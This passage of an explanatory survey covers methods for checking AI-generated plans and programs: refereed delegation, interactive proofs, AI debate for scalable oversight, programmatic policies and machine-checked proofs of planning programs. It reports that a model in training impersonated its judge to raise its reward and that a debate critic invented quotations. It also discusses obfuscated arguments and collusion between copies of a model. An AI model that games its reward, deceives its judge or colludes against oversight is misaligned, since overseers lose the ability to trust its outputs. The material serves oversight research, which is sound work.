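| 1 | After move 524,287 | Same | 524,288 |
| 2 | After move 786,431 | Different | 262,144 |
| 3 | After move 655,359 | Same | 131,072 |
| 4 | After move 720,895 | Different | 65,536 |
| … | … | … | … |
| 20 | After move 700,000 | Different | 1 |

Just before move 700,000, the five smallest disks are on peg C and disk 6 is on peg B. Alice's record has disk 6 moving from B to A next, while Bob's has the smallest disk moving from C to A. Both moves are legal, so the judge can't settle the dispute from the disks' positions alone. The judge also has to know which step the program has reached, so each state must list the function calls in progress (never more than 20 when the program prints a move). The latest call is `move(6, "B", "A", "C")`, which has just finished its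 first inner call. Its next line prints B -> A, so Alice is right.

Bob can't avoid detection by changing his claims about the execution between rounds. Whatever he answers, the search ends at a state that both parties accept, followed by one on which they differ. Because Alice is honest, the accepted state is correct, and so is her version of the next one.

A run twice as long needs only one more round. If the judge can check only single machine instructions, and each move takes about a thousand of them, the search takes 30 rounds instead of 20. Asking for more states in each round reduces the number of rounds. *BitVMX* (2024), a design for settling disputes about programs on the Bitcoin network, splits the run into n parts in each round, so that l rounds cover nˡ steps. With 32 parts, four rounds cover 1,048,576 steps, but each round requires 31 intermediate states instead of one.

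A real computer's state can fill gigabytes, so the parties exchange *hashes*, short fingerprints of the states. It must be infeasible to find two states with the same hash, or Bob could commit to one state and later reveal another. In *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee settles the final step by asking for a log of the memory that the step reads or writes, checking the log against the agreed hash, and then executing the step. The referee's effort grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps and of the memory size. The parties do far more work, since they run the whole computation and hash a complete state in every round.

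The journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), describes Quin, a prototype for Windows programs, and reports that it was practical on live cloud servers. According to *Refereed Learning* (2025), one protocol from this line of work is now used commercially, where it gives competing parties a reason to be truthful.

A reviewer can also check a prohibition this way, by adding to the state a flag that starts at 0 and switches to 1 if disk 20 ever moves from C to A. In the altered Hanoi program, the one with two extra moves, an honest party will report a final flag of 1. If the other party claims 0, the search again takes 20 rounds and stops at move 524,289, when disk 20 moves back to A. But the reviewer has to think of the prohibition first, as with the search through a macro plan.

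### One prover and random challenges

An *interactive proof* needs only one prover, which makes a claim and then answers random questions from a verifier. If the claim is false, the prover is very unlikely to pass. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) presents such proofs for ordinary computations, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in time nearly proportional to the length of the input.

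Their main tool is the sum-check protocol, which Jin explains in the lecture notes *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems* (2024). Suppose the prover claims that disk 20 never moves from C to A. Let f(i) be 1 if move i breaks this rule and 0 otherwise, so the claim is that f adds up to 0 over the run. Writing i as 20 binary digits turns f into a function of 20 variables. The two sides then replace f with a polynomial that has the same values when every variable is 0 or 1 but is also defined for other numbers. They do all the arithmetic modulo a large prime.

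In the first round, the prover leaves the first digit as a variable X, sums the polynomial over all values of the other 19 digits, and sends the result, a short polynomial in X. The verifier checks that the short polynomial's values at X = 0 and X = 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random number for X and asks the prover to justify the value there, which is a sum over 19 digits instead of 20. After 20 rounds no sum remains, and the verifier only has to check the value of the original polynomial at one random point.

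A prover who lies about the total has to send a wrong polynomial in the first round. Two different polynomials of degree at most 3 agree at no more than three points, so the wrong one almost certainly gives a wrong value at a random point. The prover must then defend another false claim, which involves one digit fewer. If the verifier picks each point from a billion numbers and no polynomial has a degree above 3, the chance that the lie goes undetected over the 20 rounds is at most 60 in a billion.

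The verifier still needs that one value at the end, which depends on what the program does. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore write the computation as a circuit made of layers of simple operations. They use sum-check to turn a claim about each layer into a claim about the layer below, until the claim is about the input, which the verifier already has.

A handout by Mašková (2024), also titled *Delegating Computation*, gives the running times for a circuit of size S and depth d (the number of layers) on an input of length n. The circuit must be regular enough for a machine with little memory to generate its description. The prover's time is polynomial in S, and the verifier's is n times a polynomial in d and log S. An honest prover always convinces the verifier, while a prover with a false claim does so at most half the time, so 20 independent repetitions reduce that chance to below one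 in a million. These guarantees require no assumptions about hashes or the prover's computing power.

When each step of a long action sequence uses the result of the previous one, a circuit that writes out the sequence directly has at least one layer per step. At that depth, the verifier saves little. The Hanoi run avoids this because a direct formula gives each disk's position after any number of moves. There is usually no such formula for an agent that reacts to what it finds.

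A person would state the claim and trust a program to check it, because no one would do the verifier's arithmetic by hand. Every operation must also be explicit enough to become part of a circuit, which excludes steps such as "decide whether this email is misleading". Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that using these methods on human judgment would mean, in effect, reading the code that implements that judgment.

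### Debate with a human judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 for questions whose smallest parts need a human answer. Two AI systems compete by arguing opposite sides, and a person decides which one wins. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large code change, where one debater acts as the code's author and the other as its reviewer. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The author traces the function on that input, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system has a different version. The person then only has to look up the version number.

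Under the 2018 theorem, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. That would include verifying any plan in a restricted form, such as the four-line loop that may never reach its goal. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always see which part of an opponent's argument is false.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed this assumption in 2024 with *doubly-efficient debate*. In their protocol, an honest debater with limited computing power can always win, but one side has to write out the complete argument, down to steps that a person could judge. The other side then picks one step for the person to judge. Li and colleagues note that the person therefore answers only one question, although the debaters' work still grows with the size of the whole argument. In the software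 example, the author would have to document in advance how and why every piece of the code works.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit with s gates can answer the question, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. One debater writes down the value of every gate, and the other points to a gate for the judge to check. For 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 for the location, one for the disputed value, and two for the gate's inputs. This count doesn't capture all the human effort, because the judge must also know what kind of gate belongs at that location, and finding that out in a real program could take an afternoon.

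### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes described a problem with debates in which the parties break a claim down as they go. A dishonest debater can make what she called an *obfuscated argument*, dividing a false claim into parts so that nobody can tell which part is false. In the standard example, Alice claims that a huge number N is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, but finding its factors could take longer than anyone can wait. Alice divides the numbers below N into ranges and claims for each range that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of her claims is false but can't feasibly find it, so he picks a range at random and almost always loses.

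The same trick fits in a two-line program:

```python
if 1 < k < N and N % k == 0:
    open_valve()
```

Here k is an input and N is a stored number with hundreds of digits. A reader who runs the fast test on N knows that some input opens the valve. But if Alice claims that none does and the debate goes through the inputs range by range, Bob can't identify the input that refutes her. Refereed delegation doesn't have this problem because it concerns a single run with known inputs, which both parties can replay. The problem arises when the claim covers every input, or when finding an error is far harder than making one.

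In *prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025), Alice divides the claim into q parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each part is true instead of having to find the flaw. Alice then picks a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that part, and in the last round a person's judgment replaces Bob's estimate. Alice's reward grows with Bob's error if she named the right direction. Suppose one of 100 parts is false and neither Alice nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 1% chance of being false, and Alice will probably pick a true part, where Bob is off by only one percentage point.

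The theorem assumes that an honest Alice can answer every part that comes up and that her argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with a factor ρ if, when each part's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the main answer changes with a probability of at most ρε. With d levels of division, an honest Alice then expects a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that needs somewhat more computation and limits her average payoff to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. The limit on her payoff doesn't depend on stability, so an unstable argument leads the judge to reject a true claim, not to accept a false one. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects the error.

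Stability seriously restricts how anyone can check a program's execution. The claim "all 1,048,575 moves are correct" naturally divides into two halves that must both hold. That gives ρ = 2 at each of 20 levels, and these factors multiply to 2²⁰, which is as large as the trace. The payoff for honesty becomes so small that the protocol saves no work over reading the moves.

Li and colleagues replaced the estimates with sampling. Alice states which parts are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or draws a part at random to debate further. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong and a random draw finds one about a quarter of the time. If she says only 50 do, a single wrong paper could overturn the claim, so Bob can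 object. Li and colleagues prove that Bob catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ on every question, whatever Alice does. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, that is at least one debate in 64, for a tree with 970,299 papers and sub-claims at the bottom level. They also prove that no protocol that can only put questions to the human judge can do substantially better.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for exact claims and debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. A reviewer of programs would then check the execution by replay or proof, and use debate for questions such as whether a simulator is realistic enough.

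### Debates with models and people as judges

The theorems assume that the honest side plays well and that the judge decides the last question correctly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with AI judges on 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, the judge heard only the proposer's defence. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. On the programming problems alone, debate helped in one of three pairings.

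In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked the solutions less often after seeing a criticism, and treated the criticism itself as evidence. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues say that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but these results favour a short exchange of answer and criticism, followed by a check, over a long argument.

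Training makes the judge's task harder, because the debaters learn what it will accept. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when there was a critic. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers.

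Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words to get this result. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations, which the judge often believed. The researchers think debate training leads players to deceive the judge by default, unless the rules restrict them.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), analyses 507 human decisions. Participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in a consultancy group fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance, which left it more room to improve, and its final accuracy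 was not much better than chance. Groups of judges who cast weighted votes did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. The statements concerned facts, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, so the experiment does not show how well people would judge a disputed step in a program.

### What the judge still depends on

If Alice and Bob report the same wrong result, the judge has no dispute to settle. Two parties who replay ordinary code are unlikely to do this by accident, unless they share a mistaken rule, such as the wrong remainder for 7 divided by −3 in Zhai and colleagues' early rules for Python. Debaters can have more in common, since Kenton and colleagues and Carro and colleagues each used one model for both sides. A client can add more parties, because one honest party is enough. The client can also make collusion unprofitable. *Outsourcing Computation* (2019) proposes a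 large reward for a party that breaks an agreement to lie and tells the truth. Debate training has a similar effect, because one side's gain is the other's loss. Both incentives work only if each party cares more about its own reward than about the success of the lie, which might not be true of two copies of an AI system with a common goal.

The judge may also be unable to evaluate the last step of a dispute. For a Windows program under Quin, that step is a single processor instruction, which few people could evaluate but any computer can. A computer can't take over when the step is a matter of judgment. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has the AI advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to a simpler point that the judge can check, and reports an average gain of 12.9% in the judge's accuracy, but this method relies less on rivalry between the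 advisers to expose a lie.

Replay is harder when a program acts on the world. A robot can't put a dropped disk back in mid-air to show what its program would have done next. If engineers record every observation and treat the recording as part of the input, two parties can establish exactly how the program responded to it, but not whether the sensors were right or what would have happened after a different action. If the program calls a language model, as in the million-step voting loop of Meyerson and colleagues, the parties also need the same model, the same random choices and hardware that rounds numbers identically. The honest party must also be available throughout the dispute, because time limits can decide it. In *Dave* (2024), a protocol for disputes over long computations, a match ends either when the referee verifies a step or when a party runs out of time.

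Even an undisputed execution can serve the wrong goal. If the person wanted the stack on peg B, Alice and Bob can both truthfully report that the recursive program puts it on peg C, and a referee who asks only about the execution won't learn of the mistake. Debate can catch it because the judge can ask "is this what I asked for?", and a debater who points out the wrong peg wins at once. This works for wishes the person would recognise when reminded of them. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises the further problem that debaters can be honest, follow the rules of the task, and still use the debate to disclose information the person would not want disclosed.

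## Experiments that generate control policies as programs

Most AI systems that learn to act don't produce a program that a reviewer could check. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a neural network by trial and error until its actions earn a high reward. The resulting policy is a set of numerical weights that nobody can read. Researchers have therefore tried to produce *programmatic policies*, which are written as code, and have compared them with neural networks and conventional planners.

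### Imitating a neural driver

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, generated programs that drive a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. Their approach, PIRL, starts with a *sketch*, a grammar that limits which programs can be searched. The driving sketch allowed branches with unknown conditions, each leading to a PID controller. A PID controller is a standard control engineering formula that compares a sensor reading with a target and adds up terms for the current gap, the gap's recent total, and how fast the reading is changing. The search has to find the conditions and the constants.

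Their algorithm, NDPS (neurally directed program search), works in four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network to drive, with no limit on its form.
2. The network drives a lap while the algorithm records the sensor readings and the network's actions. The algorithm fits a pool of candidate programs to this record, tries them on the track and keeps the one with the highest reward.
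3. The chosen program drives a lap. For each reading along the way, the algorithm computes what the network would have done and adds the answer to the record.
4. The algorithm varies the program's structure, trying shorter forms first, and tunes the constants. It keeps the version whose actions come closest to the network's over the whole record, then returns to step 3 until the reward stops rising.

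Step 3 matters because a program that drifts towards a wall gets sensor readings that never occurred while the network was driving. When Verma and colleagues left this step out, 12 hours of search produced no program that could finish a race.

One of the programs controls acceleration with a single branch: if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line (on a scale where the track runs from −1 to 1), it aims for an engine speed of 0.44, and otherwise for 0.40. The steering program is one formula that pulls the car towards the centre line. Together they use two of the 29 available sensors, engine speed and position across the track. Neither program uses data about the road ahead, so a reader can tell that the car never slows down for a bend it hasn't reached. The reader can't tell from the code whether the car will get round the bend, because that depends on the car and the track, which the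 code doesn't describe.

The programs were slower than the network they imitated. On the easier track, the average lap took 61.6 seconds instead of 54.3, about 13% longer. On the harder track, it took 2 minutes 39 seconds instead of 1 minute 50, about 45% longer. But the programs completed all four tracks they had not trained on, while the networks crashed on every one. The programs also steered much more smoothly, which Verma and colleagues attribute to the sketch.

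The branches contributed little. Without them, the lap was only 0.04 seconds slower on the easier track and about six seconds slower on the harder one. In three simpler control tasks, single-branch programs again scored below the networks. In one of these, balancing a pole on a cart, the better program kept the pole up for an average of 183 steps, while the network averaged 198 and the task counted as solved at 195.

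### Searching a space of short programs

Writing a sketch requires knowing the rough form of the answer. Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, removed most of this requirement with a method called LEAPS. They tested it in Karel, a grid world where a robot moves around walls and picks up or puts down markers. The robot has five actions and five yes-or-no perceptions, such as whether the square in front is clear. A program combines these actions and perceptions with loops and conditions.

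Changing one word of a program can change its behaviour completely, which makes it hard to improve a program in small steps. LEAPS therefore first learns a space in which nearby points represent programs that behave alike. Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs and used 35,000 for training. One neural network converts a program into a list of numbers, and another converts the numbers back into a program. The two networks learn to reproduce both the program's text and its actions, so that "repeat twice: move" ends up close to "move, move". A third network learns to predict the program's actions from the numbers, which further groups programs by behaviour.

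This training happens once, before any task is set. For each new task, LEAPS draws a batch of points from the space, decodes them into programs, runs the programs and scores them. It then draws the next batch from around the best points and repeats this until the search converges.

The table gives average scores over five runs, with a maximum of 1. One neural baseline received the whole grid as input, and the other received only the five perceptions that LEAPS programs use.

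| Task | LEAPS program | Neural policy, whole grid | Neural policy, five perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb a staircase to a marker | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Collect a marker from each corner | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Add markers where some already lie | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Find the way through a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect the markers along a house's walls | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Collect a marker from every square | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.32 |

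Given the same perceptions, the programs did at least as well as the neural policy on every task. But the scores of 0.18 and 0.45 are still poor, and results on the four-corner task varied widely between runs.

The last task was the only one on which LEAPS did clearly worse than the policy given the whole grid. Trivedi and colleagues wrote a solution to it by hand and found it longer and more complex than most of the random programs that LEAPS had learned from. Those programs averaged 18 tokens (words and symbols of the language), and none had more than 44. Training on short programs probably keeps the results easy to read, but it makes longer solutions hard to find.

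The programs didn't have to be longer to handle larger tasks. Trivedi and colleagues ran programs found on a 12 × 12 staircase and an 8 × 8 maze unchanged on 100 × 100 grids, where they still scored 1.00. The neural policies scored between 0 and 0.04, even though the one that took the whole grid as input was retrained at the new size.

An ordinary planner can also find programs whose size doesn't depend on the task. *Hierarchical Finite State Controllers for Generalized Planning* (Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson, 2019) translates the search for a program into a planning problem. One resulting program is a recursive controller with five states that visits every node of a binary tree. A tree with 20 levels has more than a million nodes. The controller also contains an unnecessary final "visit" action, which the paper leaves in because the planner generated it. A reviewer has to work out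 whether such an action does any harm.

### One Python program for a whole planning domain

In *Generalized Planning in PDDL Domains with Pretrained Large Language Models*, Silver, Dan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 for a *generalized plan*, one program that produces a plan for every instance of a planning domain. They gave GPT-4 the domain's definition and two example tasks. GPT-4 summarized the domain in words, described a strategy, and then wrote it as a Python function.

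An automatic checker ran the function on the training tasks (at most ten). If the function crashed, ran for more than 30 seconds, returned a malformed action or produced an invalid plan, the checker sent GPT-4 a description of the fault and a request to correct it, up to four times.

The prompt asked for "a simple strategy" that does not use search. Without that condition, GPT-4 often proposed a general search for a plan, and a reviewer can't read the actions from such a program.

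In the Delivery domain, a robot takes newspapers from a home base to the locations that want them. The program below follows the one that GPT-4 wrote, step for step, with different variable names and slightly shorter code:

```python
def make_plan(things, facts, goal):
    papers = [name for name, kind in things if kind == "paper"]
    places = [name for name, kind in things if kind == "loc"]
    base = next(p for p in places if ("ishomebase", p) in facts)
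    plan = []
    for place in places:
        if ("wantspaper", place) in facts and ("safe", place) in facts:
            paper = papers.pop()
            plan.append(f"(pick-up {paper} {base})")
            plan.append(f"(move {base} {place})")
            plan.append(f"(deliver {paper} {place})")
            plan.append(f"(move {place} {base})")
    return plan
```

The first line names the inputs: the objects in the task, the facts that hold at the start, and the goal. The next two lines list the newspapers and the locations, and the fourth finds the home base. The plan then starts as an empty list.

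The loop goes through the locations and skips any that don't need a paper or aren't safe. For each of the others, it takes a paper from the list and adds four actions to the plan: pick up the paper at the base, move to the location, deliver it, and move back. The last line returns the plan.

A reader can see from these 13 lines that the plan has four actions per delivery, so 50 deliveries take 200 actions. The reader can also see that every move is between the home base and a location that passed the safety test, so if the base is safe, the robot never enters an unsafe location, however large the task. The lines also show that the plan works only if the robot starts at the base and there are enough papers, and that the program checks neither condition.

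The word `goal` appears only in the first line, as in GPT-4's original. The program therefore delivers to every safe location where a paper is wanted, even if the user asked for a single delivery to one customer. The tests couldn't reveal this, because the goal in every generated task is to supply all the locations where a paper is wanted.

Silver and colleagues compared GPT-4 with PG3, which searches for a policy written as a list of rules. Two years later, in *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection*, Stein, Hodel and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on the same seven domains and ten others. The table shows the average percentage of tasks solved in the original seven domains. The two studies used different test tasks, so small differences between the GPT-4 and DeepSeek columns mean little.

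| Domain | GPT-4 | PG3 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Forest (hiking along a trail) | 100 | 100 | 86 |
| Gripper (carrying balls between rooms) | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Ferry (carrying one car at a time) | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Heavy (stacking with the heaviest item first) | 60 | 0 | 100 |
| Spanner (collecting tools along a one-way corridor) | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Miconic (running lifts in several buildings) | 1 | 100 | 83 |

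PG3 solved none of the problems in Heavy because its rules can't express "the heaviest item overall," which a general-purpose language like Python can. GPT-4 usually failed in Spanner because its strategy of collecting all the tools before tightening the nuts didn't account for the robot being unable to walk back along the corridor.

Most of GPT-4's programs solved either all the test tasks or none, so averages such as 90% mainly measure how often a run produced a working program, not how often a given program failed.

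Stein and colleagues got better results by correcting the strategy before asking the model for Python code. The model first writes the strategy as pseudocode, a structured outline in ordinary language. It then follows the outline itself to produce plans for six small tasks, and a separate program checks these plans. If a plan fails, the model identifies which part of the outline caused the error and revises it. The model writes the Python program only after this stage, making several attempts if necessary.

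With DeepSeek-V3.2, programs generated under the better of two settings solved an average of 82% of tasks across the 17 domains, compared with 56% for the method of Silver and colleagues with the same model. A conventional planner that accepts any valid plan solved 95% within the same limit of 45 seconds per task. When both the program and the planner produced a plan, the program was faster 97% of the time, and its plans were on average about 1.1 times as long as the planner's.

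DeepSeek solved 30% of tasks in Beluga, its worst domain, and 60% in Rovers. The scores don't show whether these domains have no simple program or the model failed to find one. Asking the model may not settle this. Silver and colleagues report that GPT-4 correctly identified the puzzle Sokoban as having no simple strategy, possibly because its training data included this fact, but failed to do the same for Slitherlink, which also has none.

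### Wasted moves and unstated assumptions

The programs stay the same size as tasks grow, because the same loop can handle ten packages or a thousand. The program that Stein and colleagues print for Gripper has fewer than 60 lines, and the one for Blocksworld, where a robot arm stacks blocks, has 83. Both are short enough for a person to read in full.

The Blocksworld program solved every test task, but anyone who reads it can see that it first takes every tower apart, putting all the blocks on the table, and then builds the towers that the goal requires. If the goal is to put block A on block B and there is an unrelated tower of ten blocks nearby, the program uses 18 actions to take that tower apart and never rebuilds it, because the goal doesn't mention it. If a tower of 20 blocks already stands as required, the program uses 38 actions to take it apart and another 38 to rebuild it.

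The plan checker accepts these plans because every action is legal and the goal holds at the end. A person who cared about the other tower would object, and could find the problem faster in the program's comment "Move all blocks to the table" than in a long list of actions.

Stein and colleagues read every GPT-4o and DeepSeek program that had solved all test tasks under one of their two settings. By their analysis, each program would solve every task that the domain's task generator could create, at any size. They also worked out where the GPT-4o programs would fail outside that range. The Ferry programs don't work if a car is already on board at the start, or if the goal specifies the ferry's final location. The programs' perfect test scores don't show these limitations. This is good evidence that experts can get useful information from such code, but the paper doesn't report how long the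 reading took or whether other readers would reach the same conclusions.

Most of the other evidence in these papers concerns performance (reward, lap times and the share of tasks solved), and readability is largely assumed. Verma and colleagues write that interpretability "cannot be easily demonstrated via experiments" and call their policies human-readable by construction. Silver and colleagues list people's ability to inspect programs as an advantage but don't test whether people can do it well. Trivedi and colleagues did have people edit some LEAPS programs, but their general claim is that people can trust a program more because they can read it.

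The driving program shows that a short program can still be hard to understand. It fits on three lines, and an engineer will recognise its form at once, but nobody can tell from reading it what would happen on the track if one of its constants were 30 instead of 48.79.

### The dispute over Tower of Hanoi move lists

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which started a public argument about whether a model should have to write out the actions or may supply a program instead. They tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked each one. The models solved small towers, but their accuracy fell almost to zero by around ten disks. Giving them the recursive algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Near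 the point of failure, the models also began to write less working, although they had room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models have basic difficulty with exact, step-by-step computation.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that appeared within days, was credited to C. Opus (the AI model Claude Opus) and Alex Lawsen. It argued that the experiment had counted limits on output length as failures of reasoning. The solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, which is more than some of the models could output in one answer. The comment's preliminary tests instead had several models write a function in the programming language Lua that prints this solution. It reported very high accuracy, with answers under 5,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It also pointed out that some instances of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no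 solution, so the models had been marked wrong for not solving them.

The objection about length holds for 15 disks but not for ten. At roughly ten tokens per move, the 1,023 moves for ten disks take about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that some of the models could write. The list of moves first exceeds that limit at 13 disks. The comment put that point at seven or eight disks because its formula made the answer's length grow with the square of the number of moves, when the length is only proportional to that number.

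Lawsen later said in a blog post, *When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral*, that he wrote the comment as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The comment's Lua test is therefore weak evidence, although it is not surprising that a model can write a textbook function.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argued in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that producing code for the Tower of Hanoi doesn't show that a model understands the puzzle, because such code is all over the web. Whether the model invented the function or remembered it hardly matters to a reviewer approving this program, because the induction proof is the same either way. It matters much more for a new task, where there may be no function to remember.

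Later tests supported parts of both positions. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues let models solve the Tower of Hanoi in smaller stages, which eased the limit on length, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. When a River Crossing puzzle had a solution, the models succeeded even with more than 100 pairs of travellers. In *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (2025), Song, Yue and Zhang gave models a Python interpreter and a place to store intermediate results. With these tools, reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at every level of difficulty. The million-step run by Meyerson and colleagues later showed that models can also produce a very long list of steps without error using a voting loop.

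None of these Hanoi tests can rule out that the models had memorised the algorithm. Stein and colleagues came closer by rewriting each of the seven domains from the earlier study with a new story but the same logical structure. For example, the ferry carrying cars became a squirrel carrying nuts between trees. GPT-4o's programs solved an average of 76% of tasks in both the original and the rewritten versions, so the model was not relying on having seen the original wording. It may still have recognised a familiar kind of problem behind the new story. The average fell to 35% when the researchers replaced all the names with labels such as "action_1" and "object".

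## Automated proofs and tests of generated programs

Stein and colleagues had to read their Python planning programs to establish that each would solve every task in its domain. In a follow-up, *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a proof along with the program and used a computer to check the proof. They obtained proofs for 12 of 13 planning domains. A reviewer with such a proof can read the claim it supports instead of the program.

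### From a planning domain to a theorem

The experiment uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a system for writing proofs. In Lean, a statement is a type and a proof is a value of that type. A small program called the *kernel* checks a proof by checking that the value has the right type. It does this the same way whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

The Spanner domain is a good example to follow. A man starts at a shed and walks along a one-way path to a gate, where some nuts are loose. Spanners lie along the path, and each can tighten only one nut. The experiment takes a domain like this through four steps:

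1. An ordinary Python program, with no language model in it, converts the domain into Lean from PDDL, the standard language for planning domains. Every object becomes a number. Every kind of fact becomes a function that returns true or false, so `link_p 5 6` is true if the path leads from location 5 to location 6. Each action becomes a precondition and a function that computes the next state.
2. GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, writes a Lean function called `solve`, which takes a start state and a goal and returns a list of actions. It works from a pseudocode strategy that the researchers took from the Python study and corrected where necessary. The function has to solve six small tasks before the next step begins.
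3. GPT-5.6 Sol writes a proof that `solve` is *complete*, meaning that it returns a correct plan for every valid task.
4. The kernel checks the proof. If it finds an error, the model receives the error message and tries again.

The theorem has the same form in every domain. For all start states s and goals g,

ValidInit(s) ∧ ValidGoal(s, g) ⇒ ValidPlan(solve(s, g), s) ∧ SatisfiesGoal(runPlan(solve(s, g), s), g)

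In words, if the start state and the goal meet the domain's constraints (ValidInit and ValidGoal), then every action in the plan is possible when its turn comes, and the goal holds in the final state, which runPlan computes.

Both halves of the conclusion are necessary because runPlan applies an action's effects even if its precondition fails. A plan that tightens every nut from the shed, without holding a spanner, would satisfy the goal when run with runPlan, but ValidPlan excludes it.

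This theorem covers infinitely many tasks, with paths of any length, while the verification of the Hanoi macro plan covered one puzzle with 20 disks. The theorem is false if any valid task has no solution, so the constraints must exclude every unsolvable task.

### Twelve proofs from thirteen domains

In seven domains, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the whole proof at once and corrected it in one to three further attempts. In the other six, it replied that a complete proof was too complex to write at once. Stein and colleagues then had it sketch the proof as *lemmas*, smaller statements that together give the theorem. Lean checked the lemmas one at a time, and the model repaired the faulty ones and kept those that had passed. This produced proofs for five more domains. The table shows the size and cost of some of the proofs.

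| Domain | Definitions in the program | Definitions and lemmas in the proof | Model calls for the proof | Total time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 5 | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Delivery | 3 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Logistics | 16 | 46 | 3 | 20 |
| Blocksworld | 10 | 42 | 24 | 30 |
| Goldminer | 16 | 71 | 36 | 47 |
| Spanner | 9 | 46 | 36 | 49 |
| Rovers | 17 | 66 | 45 | 54 |

Across the 12 domains, the model's proofs contain 385 definitions and lemmas, and its programs contain 114 definitions. The model also received between 65 and 293 definitions and lemmas per domain to build on. Reading the proofs would be more work for a reviewer than reading the programs, but the kernel checks the proofs, so the reviewer doesn't have to read them.

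The model found no proof for Transport, where trucks of limited capacity deliver packages. Its program still solved all the easy and medium Transport tasks from a 2023 planning competition. The program may well be complete, but a reviewer cannot tell without a proof.

The choice of domains made success more likely. The researchers left out Beluga because language models struggle to find a general plan for it, and Minigrid and Visitall because it was hard to specify which tasks are solvable. For every remaining domain except Rovers, they had already confirmed by hand that a complete Python program existed. Eleven of the 12 proofs therefore confirm by machine that the Lean version of a strategy already known to work also works.

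Rovers is the most informative case because the best Python program in the earlier study solved only 60% of the Rovers test tasks. Even there, the model started from a strategy that people had checked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can prove a program complete once it has a sound strategy, but weak evidence that it can find one. The result still goes well beyond earlier automatic methods, which Stein and colleagues describe as limited to problems such as clearing a single block or running Logistics with one vehicle.

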